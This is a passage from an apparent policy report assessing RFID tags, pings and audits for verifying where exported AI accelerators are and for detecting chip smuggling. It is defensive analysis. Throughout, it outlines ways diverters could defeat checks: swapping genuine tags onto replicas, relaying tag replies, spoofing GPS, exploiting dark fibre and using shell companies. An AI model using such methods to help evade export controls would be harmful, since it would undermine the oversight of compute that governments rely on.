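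Public-key cryptography avoids the shared secret. The tag keeps a private key, and anyone can check its answers with a matching public key that is safe to publish. A customs office could authenticate a tag without contacting a central service. However, ISO/IEC (2022) calls its public-key suite "high-weight" and recommends it especially for active tags, which have their own power. MIT's battery-free 260 GHz "tag of everything" used public-key cryptography, but it completed the full check only with external power.

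The tag also has to protect its key. Koscher and colleagues noted that low-cost physical attacks were known even against smartcards, which are much better protected than ordinary tags. Heikamp and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that nobody can extract keys from a cheap tag. A tag for accelerators would need tamper-resistant hardware tested by independent laboratories.

Giving each tag its own key limits the damage from a successful attack. Suppose extracting a key costs $10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 80,000 accelerators shared one key, an attacker would pay about 12 cents per accelerator to copy all their tags. With separate keys, the attacker would pay $10,000 per accelerator, or $800 million in total, which is nearly a third of the $2.5 billion value of the hardware in the Supermicro case.

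An accelerator's built-in key has the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting a chip's private key the main security issue in checking the chip's location remotely, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. The only special disadvantage of tags here is that a small, cheap microchip has less room for protective circuits than a large accelerator does.

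### Physical unclonable functions and radio fingerprints

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, random differences between microchips. The factory cannot control these differences, so even chips of the same design produce different outputs. Wu describes the aim as strengthening authentication without storing a long-term secret in ordinary memory, where an attacker might find it.

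In the simplest system, the manufacturer sends a new tag many challenges and records its answers. An inspector later repeats one of these challenges, compares the new answer with the recorded one, and never uses that challenge again. The manufacturer has to record enough answers to last the tag's lifetime and keep this large table secret, as it would a key.

The answers also vary a little with temperature, voltage and age, so the verifier has to accept some wrong bits. Suppose an answer has 128 bits and a genuine tag gets 5 percent of them wrong. On average, about 6 bits would differ from the record, compared with about 64 for an unrelated tag. If the verifier accepts up to 25 wrong bits, a genuine tag would almost never fail, and an unrelated tag would pass by chance about once in a trillion attempts.

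This calculation assumes that the wrong bits are independent and that an impostor can only guess. But an accelerator's heat could change many bits at once, and for some PUF designs, software trained on enough past answers can predict new ones. Designers intend PUFs to be unclonable, which testing still has to confirm for each design.

Some PUF-based systems also require more than ordinary tags can provide. Heikamp and colleagues judge that low-end RFID tags could not run one of the systems in their review. Another, called ReSC, puts the PUF in the product and links its output to the tag's identity in a database. By their estimate, ReSC needs 683 bits of tag memory for every stop on a product's route, but the most common tags have about 512 bits in total. ReSC also stores its session keys unencrypted on the tag.

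ReSC's idea of checking the product as well as the tag is still relevant to AI chips. A registry could link each tag to the key already in its accelerator. An inspector could then run the accelerator to check that its key is the one linked to the tag, which would expose a tag on the wrong chip.

An RFID reader can also look for small quirks in a tag's radio signal, a technique called radio-frequency fingerprinting. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty Quantification for Fast NFC Tag Identification using RF Fingerprinting* (2025) calls it an effective way to identify 13.56 MHz contactless tags. The technique needs no change to the tag, so it could in principle help with tags already in use. The paper notes that systems need training data from a wide variety of tags to work outside the laboratory.

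Fingerprinting would probably be less reliable on accelerators because the metal around a tag changes its signal. A genuine tag might give a different fingerprint after a technician moved its chip to another server, so a mismatch seems more useful as a reason to inspect the chip than as proof that the tag is a copy.

### Whether cloning defeats every RFID scheme

Cloning defeats schemes that identify a tag by its number alone, at least when a dishonest owner can keep the original away from cooperating readers. A factory-locked TID makes cloning harder but does not prevent it. Most tags on the market can be identified only by number, so a regulator who chose tags on price alone would get a system that smugglers could fool.

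The argument is much weaker against tags with a standard cipher, a separate key for each tag and hardware that protects the key. To copy such a tag, someone has to extract its key or get the key from the people who manage it. It would probably be easier for a smuggler to move the genuine tag to a replica, which takes no knowledge of cryptography. Someone can also relay a genuine tag's answer from another location, so authentication alone does not establish where the tag is.

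## What a tag read proves about a chip's location

Suppose a chip registry records that the tag on a certain accelerator answered a reader in a Penang data centre at noon on Monday. To conclude on Friday that the accelerator is in Penang, a regulator has to accept five premises:

1. The tag is still on or inside that accelerator.
2. The reply came from that tag and not from a clone.
3. The tag was within range of the reader.
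4. The reader was in Penang, and its operator reported honestly what it detected.
5. Nobody has moved the accelerator since noon on Monday.

Better tags help only against removal and cloning. Embedding a tag in the accelerator's package makes it harder to remove but also shortens its read range, and a well-protected secret key makes it hard to clone. Neither measure helps verify where the reader is, who operates it or what happens after the read.

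### Relays, reader positions and old reads

A direct reply is strong evidence that the tag was near the reader, because an ordinary reader can't power a passive tag from more than a few tens of metres away. But two devices, one near the reader and one near the tag, can relay the signals over the internet, so the reader can receive a genuine answer from a tag in another country. Cryptography alone doesn't prevent this, because the answer does come from the right tag with the right key.

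A reader could in principle expose a relay by timing the reply, but it has to allow the tag time to encrypt a challenge. A radio signal takes about 0.17 microseconds to travel 26 metres and back, while a relay between Penang and Shanghai would add at least 24 milliseconds, about 140,000 times as long. If the reader waited up to 50 milliseconds, though, a relay through optical fibre, which would add about 36 milliseconds, could still succeed.

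The reader's position is harder to prove. An ordinary fixed reader doesn't measure its own location, so its records show whatever location the installer entered. Adding a GPS receiver wouldn't solve this, because satellite signals may not reach it indoors and, as IAPS notes, a cheat can fake them for about $200.

A regulator could give each reader its own secret key and have trusted servers time its signed replies, which would show roughly where the reader was. Somebody could still relay answers to the reader from tags elsewhere. A regulator who can do this for a reader could usually do it for the accelerator itself, as long as the accelerator is running.

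Reads also go out of date quickly. A cargo jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour could reach any point on Earth in about 22 hours, not counting stops, so a day-old read doesn't rule out any location for the chip. Readers built into the racks could check the tags every few minutes, but the data centre's owner would run them.

Before electronic methods, companies closed this gap by keeping the chips under constant watch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run at the factory, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. It calls this expensive and prone to abuse.

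A short calculation shows how little a good report from the owner may be worth. Let d be the share of data centres that have diverted chips, q the chance that such a data centre still produces a clean report, and h the chance that an honest one does. After a clean report, the chance that the data centre has diverted chips is

d·q / (d·q + (1 − d)·h)

Suppose the chance of diversion before any report, d, is 5 percent, and the chance that an honest owner produces a clean report, h, is 98 percent. If dishonest owners run their own readers and can produce a clean report 90 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance of diversion only to 4.6 percent. If outside inspectors arrive unannounced with their own readers and only 10 percent of dishonest owners can fool them, a clean report lowers it to 0.5 percent. These inputs are invented, but the formula shows that a clean report is informative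 only if dishonest owners are much less likely than honest ones to produce it.

### Who runs the readers abroad

The US government could legally require data centres in the United States to have tag readers, and send officials to check them. Once a chip has been sold abroad, the government has to rely on sales contracts, export licences and the cooperation of other governments.

The data centre's owner would be the cheapest choice to run the readers, since its staff are already on site and may want tags for their own stock records. But the owner is also the one the regulator needs to check. Although an authenticated tag stops staff from making up a reply, they can still switch the reader off, move it or feed it replies relayed from tags elsewhere.

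Distributors and freight companies could scan chips in transit, but some diversion happens while they hold the chips. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that a logistics firm repacked the servers. Customs officers in Malaysia or Singapore would be more independent, but they enforce their own countries' laws and have limited time for an American registry.

American officials would be the most reliable operators from Washington's point of view, but there are very few of them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, has extremely constrained resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end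 up after their first export.

An inspector with a handheld reader knows where the reader is and has no reason to falsify the result. But much of the evidence then comes from having a trustworthy person in the room, and that person could also open a server and look inside. The visit also has to be unannounced. Rehman (2026) warns in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating objects off the site.

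A data centre in China that uses smuggled accelerators is unlikely to report its tag reads to the US government. A tag system would therefore collect plenty of evidence that chips are where they should be, but almost none showing a chip at an unauthorised site. Diverted chips would mostly appear in the registry as tags that were no longer being read.

### When a tag does not answer

A missing reply has at least five possible causes, and only some of them involve wrongdoing.

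| Cause | Possible clue | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody removed or destroyed the tag | Tags nearby still reply | Examining the accelerator |
| The tag failed on its own | Tags nearby still reply | Examining the accelerator, perhaps in a laboratory |
| Metal is blocking the signal | The tag replies from another angle | Moving the reader or opening the server |
| The accelerator is out of range | Other tags on the same server are missing too | Finding the accelerator |
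| No working reader is there | No tags reply at all | Checking the reader |

The last cause is the easiest to rule out. An inspector could fix a reference tag to the wall a metre from the reader. If that tag replies and the accelerators' tags don't, the reader is working. Removal and failure are much harder to distinguish, because the reader gets no reply from either a tag that somebody carefully destroyed or one that broke.

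Innocent causes can easily account for more unread tags than diversion does. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 accelerators, smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them, and none of those ever passes a cooperating reader. If 5 percent of the other 99,000 also go unread in a given month, the registry has 5,950 unread tags, and about one in six belongs to a diverted chip. If half of the 99,000 go unread because many data centres have no readers, the registry has 50,500 unread tags, too many for investigators to follow up, and only one in 50 belongs to a diverted chip.

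The absence of tag reads would be more informative if an accelerator had to identify itself to work, as a mobile phone does to make calls. As IAPS describes, every phone sends a unique number when it registers with a network, and the network can refuse a phone that has been reported stolen. A thief who wants to make calls therefore has to let the phone identify itself. An accelerator works without anyone reading its RFID tag, so a smuggler has no reason to let a reader near it.

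### Ping-based location verification

Ping-based location verification uses the chip's own secret key and network connection. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random challenge. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server.

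If the signal travels at speed v and the exchange takes time t, the chip is at most

r = v·t / 2

from the server. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance.

Suppose a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur receives a signed reply from the accelerator in Penang, about 300 kilometres away, after 8 milliseconds. The chip is within 800 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 37.5 milliseconds through fibre, and 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip is therefore not in Shanghai, though it could be in Penang, Singapore or much of Sumatra.

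The chip's holder can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a late reply may come from a distant chip or a slow network. A relay doesn't help the smuggler, because the trusted server times the whole journey. But with an RFID tag, nobody outside the data centre times the signal between the tag and the reader.

IAPS set out an early version of this approach in 2024. It distinguished finding where a chip is from the narrower problem of checking that it isn't in a restricted country. Export controls mostly need the narrower check, for which an error of several hundred kilometres is often acceptable. IAPS thought software alone could probably do this check on existing chips, and estimated that setting up and running a system for several years would cost under $1 million. It also included a case study of Japan and China using real network timing data.

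The method's accuracy depends on having a trusted server close to the chip. IAPS puts it at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not one data centre from another in the same city.

Some systems estimate distance from typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light, which gives a smaller circle but is easier to fool. IAPS warns that a cheat could use dark fibre, private cables without the usual congestion and detours. Signals on these cables arrive sooner than estimated, so the chip seems closer than it is. A verifier who relies only on the speed of light avoids this error.

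A more serious weakness is that someone could copy the key to an ordinary computer in Penang, which could answer promptly while the accelerator ran in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of by a key. They report re-identifying chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. This is encouraging, but testing a few chips gives little idea of how often two chips among hundreds of thousands would look alike.

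Pings also miss chips in transit or storage, and they can't show who is using a chip remotely.

Ansari's remark that timed messages resist spoofing better than GPS or RFID is consistent with this reasoning, but the paper is a review and doesn't test RFID. It rates mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. The comparison is also a little uneven, because GPS estimates a position and a passive RFID tag only identifies an object. Ansari usefully argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than make it impossible. An RFID tag doesn't meet even this lower standard if the owner can explain away a missing reply as a fault.

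### How CSET compares the methods

CSET's October 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips* reviewed physical, mail and video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network mapping and pings. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The study found that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

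Feldgoise didn't mention RFID in the interview. An inventory tag that the owner scans could do well on three of the four criteria. A read places the tag within metres of the reader, which is far more precise than a ping, and repeating it costs almost nothing. The regulator could also verify an authenticated tag remotely, since a server can check the tag's answer to its challenge. The method would still fail on security, because the owner controls the reader.

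| Method | Precision | Main weakness | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | One room or server | Advance notice, replicas | Yes (CSET) |
| Ping-based verification | About 10 to 1,000 km (IAPS) | Extracted keys, chips that are off | Yes (CSET) |
| GPS | About 3 to 100 m (IAPS) | Fake satellite signals | No (CSET) |
| Network mapping | About 50 to 500 m (IAPS) | Manipulated network data | No (CSET) |
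| Passive tags scanned by the owner | Metres from the reader | The owner controls the reader | No, if counted as an inventory tool |

The most precise methods in the table are not the most secure. A GPS reading that is normally accurate to 3 metres may be wrong by 3,600 kilometres if somebody fakes it, and RFID reads have the same weakness. IAPS considered GPS and network mapping probably good enough for a company that is very worried about being caught, but not for one with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat. The same seems true of RFID tags.

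If an outside inspector scans the tags, the method is a physical inspection with faster counting. It would have the strengths of an inspection and most of its costs.

According to Tavenner's interview, the CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The scenarios share a model, so a mistake in it could affect all of them. But the result makes sense, because once the software and servers are in place, another ping costs almost nothing, while another inspection may require an international flight.

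CSET concludes that pings supplemented by a small number of inspections would probably be the most effective approach. Pings would flag suspicious chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres that seemed most likely to have diverted them. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

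### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

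Fleet Intelligence is software, so it needs no RFID reader. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from the servers and the time that messages take to travel. It is also free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). An RFID system would be hard to offer for free because it needs tags, readers and people to operate them.

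Fleet Intelligence still has small coverage. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs, more than the minimum number Nvidia says the tool covers worldwide. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, no list of chips it covers and no penalty for a company that declines. It also cites a report that the tool's signed messages work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which would leave out older controlled chips such as the H100.

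Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to check that its products are still there. RFID tags would be most likely to help during those visits, particularly with older chips that can't use Fleet Intelligence. But Nvidia's announcement doesn't mention tags, and the company's staff would still need the customer to let them in.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips against diversion. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a 42–0 committee vote for the House version.

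The Act's supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the House's final version of the bill included the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The Act was not yet law as of 9 December.

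The bill does not rule out RFID tags. The Senate text defines a chip security mechanism as a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee gives examples, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site and periodic certifications by an American company. Rehman quotes similar wording on audits and inventories from the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. A tag on an accelerator could count as a physical mechanism, and an inventory could use tags.

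But the committee's text also requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". A proposed amendment to the defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), keeps this standard and gives the Commerce Department one year after enactment to impose it. A passive tag alone would probably not meet the standard. When the owner scans a tag in Penang, the read does not reliably show that the accelerator is there, and if the accelerator is in Shanghai, there may be no read at all.

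Commerce would have some room to decide otherwise. Under the March text, it only has to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at the time. It would also choose which of the listed mechanisms to require, according to Rehman, who is not writing as a lawyer. Commerce might therefore accept an inventory in which outside auditors scan embedded, authenticated tags. But the auditors would then be doing most of the verification, and they could meet the same standard by checking printed serial numbers, though that would take longer.

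The one-year deadline would also be hard to meet with embedded tags, because chipmakers would have to design a tag for the accelerator's package, test it beside the cooler and change the packaging line. For use within about a year, Avellar recommends inspections and timed messages, which need no new part in the chip.

The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia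 didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks later, which makes it hard to argue that no form of location checking is feasible. The association's objection would be much stronger against embedded RFID tags, since nobody has published a test of one on an accelerator.

Other critics doubt that location is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or a group with ties to China, and that its location alone doesn't show which. This is correct, and it applies equally to pings and tags. But it is a reason to add controls on remote access, and a server that has been moved to Shanghai is still just as much of a problem.

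Trust is another concern. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. In response, *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, argues that the text rules out requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether embedded controls would preserve foreign buyers' trust in American technology. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that Beijing has also criticised the July move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill.

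A passive tag with no wires to the accelerator would avoid part of this objection, because it can't switch the accelerator off or see what it is computing. Buyers might still dislike tags that answer any compatible reader, since a competitor who got close enough could count their accelerators. Tags could answer only readers that authenticate with a key, but somebody would then have to give a key to every legitimate inspector.

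## Passive tags in stock counts, shipments and inspections

Passive tags work best when the people holding the chips want to keep track of them. The tags usually cost no more than a few dollars, work on equipment that is switched off, and let one worker count dozens of servers in seconds. A printed serial number is cheaper, but somebody has to read it up close.

These strengths matter most before a chip reaches its data centre. Avellar's paper, which IAPS first published in August 2026, reviews ten verification methods that officials could introduce within about a year, six of them for checking location. It rates pings as highly effective, but they would miss chips diverted in transit. The paper doesn't propose RFID tags to fill this gap, so this use is inferred from what tags can do elsewhere.

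Many chips may be in storage, where they can't answer a ping. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, those chips would fill 75,000 servers at eight chips per server. At the pace of ODIN's server tests, a worker could scan all the servers in a little over six hours, not counting the walk between pallets. Reading their printed labels at one a minute would take 1,250 hours.

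Customs officers might also use tags. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officers found the chips inside 30 servers and suspected a smuggling network of using Malaysia as a transit hub. An officer with a reader could quickly compare such a shipment with its shipping documents if the smugglers had left the tags on.

### Following a server from the factory to the data centre

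A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item and when it changed hands. Companies that certify sustainable commodities already keep such records, and Avellar suggests doing the same for a random sample of exported chips. An auditor would compare the export licence and invoice with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the receiving warehouse's log. Avellar rates the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents. Tag reads would add machine-made records to the paper ones.

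Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sends a server with eight accelerators to a data centre in Penang. At the factory, staff attach a tag to the server's frame, scan it, and store its number with the serial numbers of the accelerators inside. All later reads rely on this record to connect the tag to the chips, so the regulator has to trust the manufacturer's staff to put the right tag on the right machine.

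At the port, a freight worker or customs officer scans the crate and compares the result with the export papers. The scan records the date and place of departure, and could reveal that a crate holds seven servers when the papers list eight. It doesn't show that the accelerators are still inside the servers. The regulator has to trust whoever does the scan, and the packaging has to let radio waves through. An anti-static bag with a metal coating could block the signal.

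The distributor scans the server when it arrives and when it leaves, which shows how long the distributor held it and who was supposed to receive it next. Avellar names TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the major distributors, and a regulator could plausibly get them to install readers at their warehouse doors. But distributors mostly sell to resellers, which are smaller, more numerous and spread around the world. A smuggler can also become a customer through a shell company. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), setting one up online typically takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars.

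The owner's staff take the last read at the data centre in Penang. If the regulator can trust them to do the scan, it shows that the tag from the factory has arrived.

These reads are mainly useful for narrowing down where a shipment went missing. If a server leaves the port on 3 March and never reaches the distributor, an investigator can question the freight company within days. That would help with stolen pallets and misdirected deliveries. It might not have helped in the Supermicro case, where the company that allegedly posed as the final user would have done the scanning.

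US law enforcement has put trackers in shipments for decades (Fortune, 2025). For AI chips, it hides active trackers only in selected shipments under investigation, according to a Reuters report that Fortune cites. Passive tags are cheap enough to put on every server, which would give investigators a routine record to compare with a suspect shipment.

### Chip registries and their link to the hardware

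*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early design for storing chain-of-custody records for AI chips, called the "chip owner directory". The chain of custody runs from the factory to the chip's final owner, and the directory then links the chip's unique ID to that owner. Inspectors can use the directory to pick chips at random for checking.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues developed the idea further in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to an international registry, which auditors could use to detect diversion and decide who was liable for it. They also proposed a physical identifier for chips, but left open how to add it cheaply without damaging the chip. One preliminary idea was a physical unclonable function.

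Sastry and colleagues were not very worried about chips that never enter the registry, because secretly building a factory for advanced chips is extremely hard. They were more concerned that an oppressive government could exploit a list of who owns computing power, so they suggested limiting the registry to certain chips or large volumes, which would leave out most individuals.

Later proposals kept the registry but differed on the identifier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a digital or physical ID, starting with the registry and then adding a chain of custody and random audits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a cryptographic identifier in the chip's hardware or linked to its firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. Its registry would record each chip's owners, declared use and transfers across borders.

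CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without it, the manufacturer, distributor and data centre might each keep a partial list of tags, and nobody would notice a server missing from all of them.

BIS doesn't have such a list today. According to Avellar, BIS's licence and export records show how many chips a company has received in total, not how many it has now, and BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. The exception is approved foreign data centres, called Data Center Validated End Users, which have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Tags would suit these companies because they have already agreed to count their equipment, and a scan would make the count cheaper.

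A registry is only as reliable as its link to the hardware. If the tag is on the server's case, the registry can be wrong about which server has the tag or which accelerators are in that server. Suppose 99 percent of tags are on the right server, and 97 percent of accelerators are in the server that the registry lists. If these errors are independent, about 96 percent of entries are correct. A registry of 100,000 accelerators would then have roughly 4,000 wrong entries even if no chips had been smuggled.

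Repairs cause some of these errors. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, owners of 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year. A technician who swaps an accelerator doesn't change the tag on the server's case, so somebody has to update the registry each time. An embedded tag or the accelerator's own key would stay with the chip, so the next inspection could correct the record.

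### Nuclear safeguards, military supplies and data centres

Nuclear inspectors similarly need to confirm that valuable material stays where its owner declared it. They put seals on containers to show whether somebody has opened them. Avellar also describes cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps in tamper-indicating housings, and a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. To move material undetected, an owner would have to fool several independent devices at once.

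A passive tag could seal a crate of servers if its tamper loop ran through the latch. An inspector could then check dozens of crates for broken loops without touching them. However, the loop would protect only the latch. The inspector would also need to know who had closed the crate and what was in it at the time, because a crate packed with replicas could also have an intact seal.

Avellar writes that the IAEA's heavy reliance on inspections of individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. A tag system would also miss undeclared data centres, because it would check only what owners declare.

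Most other large users of radio tags want to find their own property. The US military has put radio tags on shipping containers since the 1990s so that staff can identify supplies without opening every box. Data centres tag servers for a similar reason. This experience is good evidence that tags help with accidental losses, such as a pallet left at the wrong depot or a server that staff moved without updating the records. As with tagged freight cars, it is only weak evidence about whether tags help against diversion, because the owner wants the tags to be read.

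Cloud companies may also want help checking what they buy. At a January 2026 session of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers have to verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*). A tag with a secret key might appeal to these companies because their staff could check it on the loading dock before installing the server. Export investigators, however, worry more about other buyers.

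### An audit of 1,000 servers

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 servers in a warehouse. The owner has sent 100 of them to China and put their genuine tags on replicas, much as brokers in the Supermicro case allegedly did with printed labels. An auditor scans the warehouse in about five minutes and finds all 1,000 tags.

The auditor then picks 30 servers at random and tests whether they work. The chance that at least one of them is a replica is

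1 − (900/1000 · 899/999 · … · 871/971) ≈ 0.96

Each fraction is the chance that the next server is genuine, given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying the 30 fractions gives a 4 percent chance that the auditor misses every replica, so the tests expose the fraud about 96 percent of the time.

The result depends on what happened to the 100 servers. In the table, the auditor picks the 30 servers from the registry's list, and the owner has to produce each one.

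| What happened to 100 of the servers | Scan of every tag | Tests of 30 servers |
|---|---|---|
| The owner shipped them with their tags on | 100 tags missing | 96% chance of picking at least one that the owner can't produce |
| The owner shipped them and put their tags on replicas | Nothing missing | 96% chance of picking at least one replica |
| Staff moved them to another building by mistake | 100 tags missing | 96% chance of picking at least one that staff have to fetch |
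| Their tags broke | 100 tags missing | All 30 servers work |

The scan detects the two honest problems and the careless diversion but misses the deliberate fraud. Tags may even be easier to read on replicas than on real servers, since a replica with less metal inside could block less of the signal.

Tags can therefore speed up a count, but they don't replace testing the hardware. Reading the printed labels on 1,000 servers at one a minute would take almost 17 hours, and scanning tags instead would save nearly all of that time. If each hardware test took half an hour, which is a guess, testing 30 servers would take 15 hours and testing all of them would take 500. An auditor with two working days could scan every tag and test 30 servers, but wouldn't have time to read every label and run those tests.

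The number of tests needed depends heavily on how many servers the owner has diverted. If only 10 of the 1,000 servers were replicas, an auditor who tested 30 would have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and would have to test about 260 to have a 95 percent chance. Ten servers hold 80 accelerators, worth about $2.5 million at the price in the Supermicro case, so a diversion small enough to be hard to detect in one visit could still be profitable.

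A server that lights up and starts might still contain a cheap computer and no accelerators, so the auditor should ask every accelerator inside to sign a fresh challenge with its own key. The server should be on an isolated network during the test, since a replica could otherwise relay the challenge to a genuine accelerator elsewhere. The auditor, not the owner, has to choose the servers and keep them in sight until the test is over. In a warehouse, the auditor may also need to bring in power. Eight 700-watt accelerators draw 5.6 kilowatts at full load, though a simple identity check would need less.

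Even an honest owner can fail part of the test. The 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 accelerators, and technicians would replace about 36 of them in a year at the rate in the Illinois study. If nobody updated the registry and the 36 were all in different servers, a test of 30 servers would find at least one unfamiliar accelerator about two-thirds of the time. A server with no accelerators is much harder to explain than one unfamiliar accelerator with a repair record, which is probably an honest mistake.

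Several proposals for AI chips already use random checks like these. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors who pick chip identifiers at random from those reported at a site, then check that the chips are there. Avellar adds that inspectors should make sure the equipment works and look for signs of tampering on its labels. For a stronger check, Avellar suggests screening chips by serial number first, then confirming with cryptographic proof from a running chip. A passive tag could speed up the first screen.

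Inspections of this kind seem affordable. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that private auditors visit data centres, count the servers and examine a few at random. About 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. By comparison, BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year for all the goods it controls and has one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia.

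Officials could also request chips at random for inspection. Under Avellar's proposal, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chosen accelerator to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would have to watch for replicas and for serial numbers moved from one chip to another. An embedded tag with a secret key might be quite useful, because staff could hold a reader right against the package without needing a server to run the accelerator. Avellar rates return requests as highly effective, while CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than pings. Tags wouldn't settle that disagreement, since an owner could still send in one genuine accelerator after diverting others.

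Scans and functional tests can't show what happens to the chips after the auditor leaves. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The chips were real, so they could have passed every test during the inspection. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install security cameras after counting the chips, to make sure the declared chips stay in the data centre.
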